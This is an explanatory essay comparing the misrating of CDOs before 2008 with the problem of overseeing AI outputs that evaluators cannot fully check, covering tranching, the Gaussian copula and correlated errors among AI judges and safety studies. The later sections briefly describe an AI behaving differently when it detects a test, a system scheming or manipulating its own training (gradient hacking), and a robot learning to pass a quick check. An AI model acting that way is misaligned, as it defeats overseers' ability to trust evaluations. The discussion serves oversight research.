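# CDO ratings and the oversight of AI outputs that evaluators cannot understand

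## CDOs, credit ratings and the problem of overseeing capable AI

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts whose payments go to several classes of investor in a fixed order. In the years before 2007, banks sold hundreds of billions of dollars of CDOs built on American home loans. Many buyers could not analyse these securities and relied on grades from credit rating agencies, private firms that publish opinions on how likely a debtor is to pay. The agencies gave much of this debt their highest grade, AAA, and much of the AAA debt later failed.

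People who oversee advanced AI systems have a related problem. They have to approve computer code, research findings and safety arguments that they cannot fully check. In both cases, an evaluator (a person, firm or AI system) judges an artifact (the thing being evaluated), and others rely on the verdict. The advantage of studying the financial case is that researchers already know which AAA securities lost money, how much and, roughly, why.

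### From home loans to CDOs

A lender first sold a few thousand mortgages to a special purpose vehicle, a legal shell with no other business. The vehicle paid for them by issuing bonds, and the homeowners' monthly payments went to the bondholders. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains that if every bond had an equal claim on those payments, the bonds would have the average credit quality of the loans. Issuers wanted to sell something safer, so they divided the claims into tranches that take losses in a set order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses in the pool, and a senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are worthless. A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool that ranks below it and protects it from losses.

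Between 1998 and 2007, issuers packaged $5.8 trillion of American mortgages in this way without the backing of a government agency, according to *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012). About $2.5 trillion of that went into deals made up mostly of subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. A subprime deal produced a large amount of AAA debt and a thin layer of bonds rated BBB, a middling grade. These BBB bonds were among the first to take losses and had few natural buyers.

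From 2002 until the subprime market shut down, roughly nine tenths of all BBB subprime bonds ended up in CDOs. The manager of an asset-backed security (ABS) CDO bought tranches from many earlier securitisations, pooled them, and issued new ranked tranches against the pool, again with AAA debt at the top. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 of these deals, worth $641 billion at issue. Forty-eight of them, worth $31 billion, pooled mainly the tranches of other CDOs and were known as CDO-squareds.

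### Two bonds

Coval and colleagues explain the arithmetic with a pool of two bonds. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The pool backs two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior tranche pays unless both default.

The risk of the senior tranche is therefore the probability that both bonds default, which cannot be calculated from the two separate 10 percent figures alone. If the defaults are independent, this probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the bonds always default together, it is 10 percent, and the tranche is no safer than either bond. Between these extremes, it depends on the default correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the default events themselves. If each bond defaults with probability *p*, the probability that both default is *p*² + ρ*p*(1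 − *p*), which here is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Default correlation | Senior tranche defaults | Junior tranche defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 20 percent because tranching moves losses between investors without changing the total. The safety of the senior tranche therefore depends entirely on the junior tranche absorbing losses first and on the bonds not failing at the same time.

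Larger pools strengthen the effect. With three independent bonds, the most senior of three tranches defaults only 0.1 percent of the time and the middle one 2.8 percent, so two thirds of the money is in tranches safer than any of the bonds. The junior tranches can also be pooled and divided into tranches again. Two junior tranches from separate two-bond pools, each with a 19 percent chance of default, yield a new senior tranche with a 3.6 percent chance of default, again assuming that all the bonds default independently. In deals of realistic size, modest errors in the estimated correlation were enough to mean that a tranche rated AAA had a fair chance of default.

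### What a rating claimed, and who relied on it

John Moody began selling guides to railroad bonds by subscription in 1909, and imitators followed. Mayer (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, describes how the field narrowed to three firms: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. All three started as publishers that charged readers for their manuals. Around 1970 they began to charge bond issuers instead. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, lets the seller of a security choose and pay its evaluator.

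S&P and Fitch grade only the likelihood of default, and Moody's grades only the expected loss, which is that likelihood multiplied by the severity of the loss (MacKenzie 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*). The agencies stress that the grades only rank securities, but Fitch assigned default rates to them for its CDO model. It estimated that 0.19 percent of corporate bonds rated AAA at issue default within ten years, compared with 3.74 percent for BBB and 10.18 percent for BB+, the first grade below investment grade. On that scale, the bonds in the two-bond pool are about BB+. The senior tranche made from them falls between AA and AA− if defaults are independent, and at BB+ if they are perfectly correlated.

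None of this shows a buyer whether the price is fair or whether anyone will want the security next year. Buyers and officials inferred these things from the rating anyway. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, later admitted that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell.

The agencies also rated structured products with the same letters they had used for decades on company debt, but about 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1 percent of corporate issues.

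Laws and contracts then tied investment decisions to the ratings. MacKenzie cites a 2007 survey which found that over 100 federal laws and 50 regulations in the United States incorporated credit ratings, and that 74 percent of the American fund managers in its sample (78 percent of the Europeans) worked under a minimum-rating rule. They could not invest in a security rated below the minimum, whatever they thought of it. According to Mayer, state insurance commissioners came to bar insurers from buying bonds rated below BBB, and insurers had to sell any bond that fell below that rating. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated debt. A 2001 change to the American capital rules, the Recourse Rule, made the top ABS CDO tranches even more attractive to banks, according to Miller in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*. S&P attached a warning to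 its ratings that nobody should rely on them when making an investment decision.

Many people in the market had little besides the ratings to rely on. James Cayne, the former head of the investment bank Bear Stearns, recalled that nobody there was equipped to tell whether one bank's AA security was better than another's. Cordell and colleagues could find no information about the underlying assets for ten of the 727 CDOs they studied. They infer that investors in those ten probably had only the rating to rely on. The ten lost significantly more than otherwise similar deals.

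Even a diligent buyer could not realistically have read all the documents behind a CDO-squared. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability, estimated that an investor would need to read more than a billion pages. The magazine CJR was among those that repeated the figure, but it is too high because of an error in Haldane's formula. His typical CDO-squared has a 300-page prospectus and holds tranches of 125 ABS CDOs. Each ABS CDO has its own 300-page prospectus and holds 150 mortgage securities, each with a 200-page prospectus. The formula multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses, when it should add them. One ABS CDO takes 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages, as his own table shows, and the whole CDO-squared takes 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million. This assumes no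 overlap between the pools, so the true number would be lower. Haldane's point still holds, because one reader covering a page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than thirty working years to read 3.8 million pages.

### How badly the ratings failed

How badly CDOs did in the crisis depends on the measure, and accounts often mix several. A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, a market price is what a buyer will pay today, and a write-down is principal that investors do not get back.

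Judging by downgrades, the ratings failed on a large scale. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31 percent of all the ABS CDO tranches it had rated, and 14 percent of those initially rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches from ABS CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to "junk", meaning below investment grade. Mortgage bonds were downgraded too, and over 2007 and 2008 there were more than 11,000 downgrades of structured securities that had been rated AAA. A Senate panel concluded that the sudden mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other event, the immediate trigger of the crisis (Insurance Journal, 2011). That is plausible given the rules just described, because when laws and mandates cite a grade, a downgrade forces investors to sell or find more capital, even if every borrower in the pool is still paying.

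Losses are harder to judge from prices. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses across the financial system at $1.4 trillion, including $290 billion in ABS CDOs, the largest single category. But the estimate valued securities at panic prices. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, note that many securities had stopped trading altogether in 2007, so they had no market price.

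The write-downs accumulated over years and differed greatly between two groups of AAA securities. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments on mortgage bonds issued up to 2008 without government-agency backing. By the end of 2013, the bonds originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent of their principal on average, and the subprime bonds in this group had done better than the rest. That is still a poor result for AAA. At Fitch's ten-year default rate of 0.19 percent, the average loss would be at most 0.19 percent, even if every default wiped out the whole bond. But the Fitch figure is an average over good and bad decades, and this was one of the worst on record for American housing. Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA mortgage bonds modest, which seems fair.

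No such defence is available for ABS CDOs. Cordell and colleagues put total write-downs at $420 billion, or 65 percent of everything issued. Investors had suffered 71 percent of that by March 2011, and the rest is an estimate. Senior AAA tranches lost 55 percent on average and junior AAA tranches lost 80 percent, with more than half of the junior ones losing everything. Deals from 2007 did worst, with write-downs of 84 percent, but even those from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20 and 29 percent.

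According to Mayer, more than 70 percent of S&P-rated mortgage securities were "near or in default" by the end of 2008. Figures like this are often quoted, but Mayer's is hard to compare with these numbers because it counts securities rather than dollars, covers every rating from AAA down, and combines securities that had missed payments with those expected to miss them.

The subordination figures explain much of the split. On average, AAA bonds in a subprime deal had a cushion of 23 percent, so mortgage losses had to exceed 23 percent before those bonds lost anything. Forecasts in early 2007 put mortgage losses at 3 to 5 percent. The junior AAA tranches of a CDO built on BBB bonds had a similar cushion, 25 percent, but it consisted of BBB bonds, and mortgage losses of around 8 percent would wipe out all of those more or less together. Losses of about twice the forecast were therefore enough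 to make the entire CDO worthless, while it would have taken five to eight times the forecast to affect the AAA mortgage bonds.

According to the FCIC, the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the heaviest losers on CDOs included firms that had arranged the deals (Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS) and firms that had insured them (AIG, Ambac and MBIA). They had kept the AAA and "super-senior" tranches because they believed their own models, so deliberate deception of buyers cannot be the whole explanation.

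### Scalable oversight and three gaps

AI researchers came to the evaluator's problem because good feedback takes time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work properly only by inspecting it for hours. Training requires far more judgments than anyone could make that way, so the designer relies on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to pass the check without cleaning properly. They called this problem "scalable oversight".

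As language models improved, the emphasis moved from the cost of supervision to whether supervisors were competent to judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun, Perez and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, people without special expertise answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and did better than either the chatbot or the people alone. The term "scalable oversight" now covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably judge without help.

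"Cannot judge" has at least three meanings, and they call for different remedies.

An evaluator may lack time. Suppose an AI system changes a large program, runs some tests and submits the result for approval. A competent engineer could find out in a few days whether the change is sound and whether it opens a security hole. If the system submits two hundred changes a day, each gets only a few minutes. Methods that let evaluators check more per hour can then help a great deal, even if they don't help anyone understand what was previously beyond them. Delay is a separate problem from volume, because a correct verdict may arrive after the system has moved on to other work.

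The evaluator may instead lack skill. More time will not help a reviewer who does not know the field, though someone else could do the job. Cayne's bank was in this position with other firms' AA securities. MacKenzie found that some CDO buyers understood the models behind the ratings well but many did not, and that the market would have been quite small if buyers had needed to understand them. Expert reviewers, where they exist, can close a skill gap. AI assistants that explain the work can perhaps close it too, if the reviewer has some reason to trust the explanation.

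The hardest questions are those that nobody has a method to settle. CDO analysts needed to know how closely defaults would move together in conditions that had not yet occurred. MacKenzie describes this correlation as something nobody could observe in any straightforward sense, and some practitioners came to suspect that it was only a by-product of inadequate models. Available methods may also be unable to settle whether an AI system will remain safe in situations unlike any in which people have tested it. Extra staff will not help an evaluator answer such a question, but the evaluator can ask for a weaker claim, limit what depends on the answer, or withhold approval.

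These categories are hard to separate in practice. If checking one action would use up a project's whole budget, it hardly matters whether the obstacle is time or method. How much of the CDO disaster belongs in each category is also debatable. Cordell and colleagues insist that everything was public and therefore knowable, and they did trace the securities through layers of deals, using specialist data and software. Finding the overlap between supposedly diversified pools was therefore a matter of time and skill, but future house prices were not in any prospectus.

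Bankers designed CDOs with the rating criteria in mind, but a finished CDO carried the same risk whether or not an analyst was examining it. An AI system, by contrast, may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. An analyst who checks a random tenth of the loans in a pool learns something about the other nine tenths. People can draw the same kind of inference from a sample of an AI system's actions only if the system cannot tell which actions they will inspect, or would behave no differently if it could.

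## How tranching and the Gaussian copula magnified small errors

In the two-bond pool, the safety of the senior tranche depended on one unknown number, the correlation between the two defaults. A pool of a hundred bonds contains 4,950 pairs, and even knowing the correct correlation for every pair would not determine the probability that thirty bonds default together. Banks and rating agencies had to get that probability from a model, and most used the Gaussian copula, which combines separate default probabilities into one joint distribution using correlated normal variables.

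### A shared factor and a private factor

*‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) identifies the work of Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, as the first Gaussian copula model in finance, although nobody called it that at the time. Vasicek developed it in the 1980s while working for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. To set the terms, the firm had to estimate how likely it was that many borrowers would default at once. The banks did not take up the offer.

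In the model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when the loan falls due. A number *X*ᵢ stands for how well the assets of borrower *i* have done, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It has two parts:

*X*ᵢ = √*r* · *Y* + √(1 − *r*) · *Z*ᵢ

The shared factor *Y* is the same for every borrower and roughly represents the state of the economy. The private factor *Z*ᵢ is specific to one borrower and covers events such as a lost lawsuit. All these factors are independent standard normal variables. The square roots keep the variance of *X*ᵢ at 1 and make the correlation between any two borrowers' *X* values equal to *r*. This *r* is the asset correlation, which differs from the default correlation ρ in the two-bond example.

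A borrower defaults if *X*ᵢ falls below a threshold *c*. Let N(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and let N⁻¹ be the inverse of N. Each borrower has default probability *p* when *c* = N⁻¹(*p*). For a default probability of 5 percent, *c* is −1.645.

Now suppose that *Y* is known. Only the private factor is still uncertain, and the borrower defaults if *Z*ᵢ is below (*c* − √*r* · *Y*)/√(1 − *r*). The default probability given the shared factor is therefore

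*p*(*Y*) = N( (N⁻¹(*p*) − √*r* · *Y*) / √(1 − *r*) )

With *p* at 5 percent and *r* at 0.20, a borrower has a 3.3 percent chance of default when the economy is average (*Y* = 0). The chance rises to 9 percent when *Y* is one standard deviation below average and to 20 percent when it is two below.

Once *Y* is fixed, the borrowers default independently of each other, because nothing but their private factors remains. In a very large pool these private differences average out, and the share of loans that default is almost exactly *p*(*Y*). That share exceeds some level *x* whenever *Y* is low enough. Solving for *Y* gives the large-pool formula:

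P(share defaulting > *x*) = N( (N⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *r*) · N⁻¹(*x*)) / √*r* )

Vasicek set out this limit in a confidential note, *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek 1991), and later published the full derivation in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek 2002). The derivation assumes that all borrowers have the same default probability, that every pair of borrowers has the same correlation, and that no loan dominates the pool.

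"Gaussian" describes the model's hidden variables, which follow a bell curve, but not the portfolio's losses. Vasicek considers a lender whose loans each have a 1 percent chance of default, with an asset correlation of 0.4. To keep its own risk of failure at 1 in 1,000, the lender needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations of the portfolio's losses. If losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 would be enough. The model therefore allows for rare, very large losses, and its faults are less obvious than simply ignoring them.

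### What Li added

Vasicek's formula covers a single period, at the end of which each borrower has either defaulted or not. J.P. Morgan's CreditMetrics, released in 1997, also covered a single period, but it used computer simulation so that borrowers could differ from one another. David Li, who had trained as an actuary and statistician, also wanted to know when each borrower would default.

*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) treats the time until a company defaults like a person's remaining lifetime. Each company has its own curve *F*(*t*), the probability that it defaults by time *t*, which analysts can estimate from the prices of its bonds. They must then combine the curves into a joint distribution. Actuaries had faced a similar problem with annuities for married couples, because one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. According to MacKenzie and Spears, Li had taught alongside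 one of the actuaries who used copulas to model this "broken heart" effect. Those actuaries found that allowing for the effect lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent.

A copula is a function that takes the separate probabilities and returns the joint one. For two companies, the Gaussian copula gives

P(*T*₁ ≤ *t*₁ and *T*₂ ≤ *t*₂) = N₂( N⁻¹(*F*₁(*t*₁)), N⁻¹(*F*₂(*t*₂)); *r* )

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the default times and N₂ is the joint distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation *r*. Li showed that CreditMetrics had been using this function for one-year defaults all along, with the asset correlation as *r*. That link to a familiar system helped the Gaussian version spread, although Li also described other copulas and wrote that the problem of joining the curves has no unique solution.

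Li gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if any of five identical companies defaults within two years. With the companies' default curves held fixed, the contract is worth 58 cents if they default independently and 16 cents if they always default together. The holder therefore loses when correlation rises, as the holder of a senior tranche does.

### A senior tranche with a 12 percent cushion

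Take a very large pool of loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. When a loan defaults, the lender recovers half. The pool should lose 2.5 percent on average, and the senior tranche starts to lose money only when losses pass 12 percent, nearly five times that. Since each default costs half a loan, 24 percent of the loans must default first, so *x* is 0.24. At an asset correlation of 0.20, the large-pool formula gives

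N( (−1.645 + 0.894 × 0.706) / 0.447 ) = N(−2.27) ≈ 1.2 percent

The table gives the probability that losses reach the senior tranche for this and other inputs.

| Asset correlation | Each loan defaults with probability 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001% (about 1 in 100,000) | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.40 | 4.1% | 7.9% | 12.3% |

On Fitch's scale, AAA debt has about a 0.1 percent chance of default over five years. With a loan default probability of 5 percent and an asset correlation of 0.05, the tranche is far safer than AAA requires. At a correlation of 0.20 it deserves roughly an A−, and at 0.40 it falls just below investment grade. The expected loss on the pool is 2.5 percent in all three cases, so an analyst who checked only the average quality of the loans would see no difference.

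Errors in the two inputs also reinforce each other. If an analyst assumes a 5 percent default probability and a correlation of 0.05, but the true values are 10 percent and 0.20, the risk to the senior tranche is 1 in 14 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Confusing default correlation with asset correlation can also cause a large error. For loans with a 5 percent default probability, an asset correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.06. An analyst who measured the default correlation correctly but entered 0.06 as the asset correlation would conclude that losses reach the tranche less than once in 20,000 times, when the correct figure is about once in 85.

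### Forty pools of a hundred bonds

Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO-squared, a CDO whose pool consists of tranches from other CDOs. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, which put it just below investment grade on Fitch's scale, and investors got back half their money after a default. The junior tranche of each pool took losses up to 6 percent, the mezzanine (middle) tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into the CDO-squared and divided it at the same points.

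In the original pools, the junior tranche lost money 97.52 percent of the time and the mezzanine tranche 2.07 percent of the time. The mezzanine tranche was rated BBB−, and the senior tranche, with 88 percent of the capital, was rated AAA. The CDO-squared contained only BBB− tranches, yet 94 percent of it, everything above the junior tranche, was rated AAA.

Coval and colleagues set the "pairwise bond default correlation" in this simulation at 0.20, and a footnote explains that the correlation between the hidden variables controls it. On that reading, 0.20 is an asset correlation, and the large-pool formula gives a tranche with a 12 percent cushion a rating of about A−, well short of AAA. If 0.20 were instead the correlation between the default events themselves, the tranche would do worse, with losses reaching it about 5 percent of the time.

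The published results do fit if 0.20 is the weight on the shared factor, √*r*, which makes the asset correlation 0.04. A pool of 100 such bonds then has about a 2.5 percent chance of no defaults, which matches the junior tranche's published default probability of 97.52 percent. The senior tranche's published ratings at 0.40 and 0.60 also fit asset correlations of 0.16 and 0.36. The baseline pool is therefore much better diversified than its label suggests, and its results are not comparable with the table above. The simulation is still useful for comparing one layer of tranching with two.

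The next table gives some of the ratings they obtained after changing one input at a time, without plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation setting 0.40 | Setting 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
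| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

Doubling the default probability to 10 percent cut the expected payoff of an ordinary CDO's senior tranche by only 0.01 percent. The tranche's rating still fell to A, because the top ratings lie so close together that a negligible expected loss can mean a downgrade. The same increase in default probability cut the expected payoff of the AAA mezzanine tranche in the CDO-squared by half.

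The second layer, the CDO-squared, is more fragile because it is built from mezzanine tranches, which are very sensitive to errors in the bonds' estimated default probability. If that probability is 7.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the chance that losses reach a first-round mezzanine tranche is roughly 11 percent instead of about 2 percent in the same model. An estimate that is too low by a third for the bonds therefore makes the estimate used for the CDO-squared too low by a factor of about five. Mezzanine tranches are also thin. Once losses in the pool pass 6 percent, another 6 percent wipes out the tranche, so the 50 percent recovery on the bonds offers its holders little protection.

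The senior tranche of the CDO-squared looks safe in most of the table but drops from AAA to B when the default probability rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. An analyst who tested only moderate errors would have missed the drop. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. But subprime pools all depended on American house prices, so real ABS CDOs were probably more fragile than the simulated ones.

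### Why senior tranches fail in bad times

In a large pool with an asset correlation of 0.20, losses reach the senior tranche only when *Y* is more than 2.27 standard deviations below average, so the tranche never fails in an average economy. A single bond from the same pool still has a 3.3 percent chance of default when *Y* is zero, because its issuer can run into trouble of its own. Pooling many bonds removes this issuer-specific risk and leaves only the shared risk.

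Coval and colleagues compare a senior tranche to a digital call option on the stock market, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the market ends above a chosen level and nothing otherwise. A seller can give the option any probability of failure, and so in principle any credit rating, by choosing the level. A catastrophe bond, at the opposite extreme, pays unless a natural disaster such as an earthquake strikes. Both could have the same rating, since a rating doesn't reflect whether the loss is likely to come in a slump. Investors should demand a higher return on the security that fails in a slump, when their other investments are also falling. Coval and colleagues found that senior CDO tranches did not pay nearly enough extra to cover this risk.

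Diversifying across senior tranches does not help much either. In the large-pool model, senior tranches with identical terms from ten pools that share the same *Y* all suffer losses at the same time. Similarly, approval from five AI systems may be worth little more than approval from one if the five make mistakes for the same reasons.

### What the Gaussian form leaves out

Two pairs of risks can have the same correlation but differ in how often both risks in a pair reach extremes together. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) demonstrates this with 5,000 pairs of normal variables drawn from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which ties high extremes together more strongly. Both sets had a linear correlation of about 0.7. Both variables exceeded 2 in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five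 Gumbel pairs. The last two counts are too small to prove much alone, but they agree with the theory.

Tail dependence is the probability that one variable is extreme given that another is equally extreme, in the limit as "extreme" becomes rarer. For the Gaussian copula, this limit is zero at any correlation below 1. At an asset correlation of 0.20, if one borrower has an outcome in its worst 5 percent, another has about a 10 percent chance of an outcome in its own worst 5 percent. That chance falls to 3.4 percent for the worst 1 percent and 0.7 percent for the worst 0.1 percent. For the Gumbel copula that Donnelly and Embrechts used, the corresponding probability at the high end levels off at about 59 percent. They object that corporate defaults cluster in a crisis, while the Gaussian model makes the most extreme ones nearly independent.

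It is harder to say how much this distorted ratings. A default with a 5 percent probability is not a very extreme event, and an analyst can make joint defaults more common under the Gaussian copula by raising the correlation. But a single correlation should then fit every tranche of the pool, and in practice it did not. The correlation that traders calculated from each tranche's market price was always higher for the safest tranche than for the mezzanine ones, a pattern they called the correlation skew.

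However, the skew is weaker evidence about extreme losses than it appears. A practitioner explained the skew to MacKenzie and Spears by saying that nobody would read a prospectus and hire a lawyer to earn an extra 0.03 percent a year, so even a nearly riskless tranche had to offer about 0.1 percent.

The shared factor also has no link to anything measurable. Donnelly and Embrechts note that a model without the economic causes of default is of limited use for stress tests. A bank can work out what happens when *Y* equals −3, but the model does not connect that value to a particular fall in house prices. Researchers had published warnings about the choice of model well before the crisis. *Tail Behavior of Credit Loss Distributions for General Latent Factor Models* (Lucas, Klaassen and colleagues, 2002) showed that extreme credit losses depend directly on the form of the factor model and on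 the tails of its factors.

### Did the formula cause the crisis?

In the best-known accusation, published in *Wired* as *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for much of the damage and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limitations because it was making them so much money.

The people who built these models knew their faults. A companion article, MacKenzie and Spears's *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), draws on interviews with 29 "quants", or financial modellers. Eight of the interviews took place before the crisis, when the quants had no disaster to excuse. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth came closest to defending it but admitted that it tends to underestimate extreme events. Five people is a small sample, but their criticisms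 also appeared in the trade press of the time.

They kept using the model largely because of how banks paid traders and checked their work. A trader who sold a ten-year CDO contract wanted the bank to count all the expected profit toward that year's bonus. Auditors became stricter about this after the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company that had booked future profits freely. They wanted observable inputs and evidence that the trader had hedged the deal by offsetting its risks with other trades. In practice, they accepted a correlation as "observed" if the trader had derived it from market prices with the standard Gaussian model. Risk controllers generally used the same model to judge the hedges.

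A bank with a better model could even have lost money. One quant explained that as long as everyone else priced CDOs with the Gaussian copula, the correct hedges would look wrong and might produce losses for years. Banks were also pushed toward the same model by a monthly comparison in which they priced the same hypothetical CDOs and saw each other's answers. Accountants were pleased when their bank was close to the average. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became the market standard, but the bank itself adopted it about a year later, because everyone else had.

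The model stayed in use after visible failures too. In May 2005 S&P downgraded General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, and several hedge funds and banks lost heavily on trades in CDO tranches. On some days no correlation value could make the standard model reproduce market prices. This happened more often in the crisis that began in 2007. Quants responded by letting recovery rates fall when the shared factor was low, and kept the rest of the model.

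All this concerns the derivatives departments of investment banks, which dealt mainly in CDOs based on corporate debt. Their losses were bad, but an interviewee put them on the scale of a billion dollars, whereas it took something like $20 billion to $50 billion to bring down a global bank. Losses of that size came from ABS CDOs, where the Gaussian copula mattered mainly through the rating agencies.

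Li's own contribution had little to do with it. S&P's CDO model covered only a single period until December 2005, and Fitch never adopted Li's version. Donnelly and Embrechts write that all three agencies had adopted "the model" by the end of 2004, which is consistent with these dates if "the model" includes the older single-period versions.

The inputs to the copula probably did more harm than its Gaussian form. In 2001 S&P set the correlation between two asset-backed securities of the same kind, such as two subprime bonds, at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. A rough calculation with the large-pool formula shows how much a tranche's rating depended on this number. It assumes that the pool holds BBB bonds that default at Fitch's rate for corporate debt, about 1.9 percent over five years, that half the money is recovered after a default, and that the tranche has a 25 percent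 cushion, like the junior AAA tranches of ABS CDOs. At a correlation of 0.3, the probability that losses reach the tranche is less than 0.01 percent, which is easily low enough for AAA. At 0.9, which is closer to how the subprime bonds behaved, the probability is 1.4 percent and the tranche deserves about a BBB+. An analyst could therefore have refused the AAA rating while still using the Gaussian copula.

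The default probabilities were also too low because they were based on years of rising house prices. The agencies' CDO groups accepted their colleagues' ratings of the mortgage bonds instead of analysing the loans again. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that it would be unreasonable to blame the Gaussian copula in itself. They put more weight on how the agencies organised their work and on bankers who deliberately exploited the ratings.

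Their findings also help to explain how banks could lose so much on securities rated with a model their own quants disliked. Mortgage departments often handled ABS CDOs, and they did little of what derivatives specialists considered proper modelling. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it had used. He got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own.

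## Correlated errors among AI judges and in AI safety evidence

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, for instance to grade its answers or look for dangerous behaviour. Because any single judge makes mistakes, they may ask several and take the majority verdict. The majority is wrong only when most of the judges are wrong on the same case, so its reliability depends on how correlated their errors are, just as the safety of a senior tranche depends on how correlated defaults are.

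### Three judges and ten studies

Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If the judges always err together, every verdict is unanimous, which makes the panel look more convincing, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

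Pooling safety evidence carries the same risk. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all ten would mislead if it were, that chance is at least 5 percent, roughly 500,000 times higher.

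Extra studies of this kind soon stop helping. If each study still misleads 20 percent of the time overall, the chance that all of them mislead is 7.4 percent with two studies, 5.4 percent with three and 5.0 percent with ten. The correlation between any two studies is only 0.21, and a Gaussian copula fitted to that correlation would put the chance that all ten mislead at about 0.3 percent rather than 5.0 percent.

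### Combining research into one safety assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. That research would end in an overall safety assessment, which would combine many papers into an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Even if every paper is right about its own uncertainty, the combined estimate can be far too confident if it accounts incorrectly for how those uncertainties are related.

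They trace the correlation to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents with the same weights, training data and reward signal are likely to make the same mistakes. Reviewers share biases, so a mistake that gets past one may get past them all. The papers may also rely on the same methods and concepts. In one example, ten papers all assume the "persona selection model", one theory of what governs an agent's behaviour.

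Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique for examining a model's internals. Checking every pair of papers would miss others. Suppose three studies each mislead 20 percent of the time, and any two of them mislead together 4 percent of the time, as independence predicts. If all three are independent, they mislead together 0.8 percent of the time. But with the same pairwise rates, that figure could be as high as 4 percent if the third study always misleads when the other two do.

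The correlation can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a system manipulates its own training. Researchers studying earlier systems may reasonably have treated this as out of scope. If the next system learns to do it, every conclusion that depended on its absence fails at the same time, and no one could have predicted this from the past record of the researchers' papers.

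According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for how the errors in different studies are related. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and the method breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument. If every step holds, so does the conclusion. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead, so a judge could assess every study correctly and still not know the probability of the conclusion, because that also depends on how the studies' errors are related.

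Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often safety studies fail together. The available measurements are of language models answering questions with known answers, so they are most relevant to correlation that comes from the agents.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

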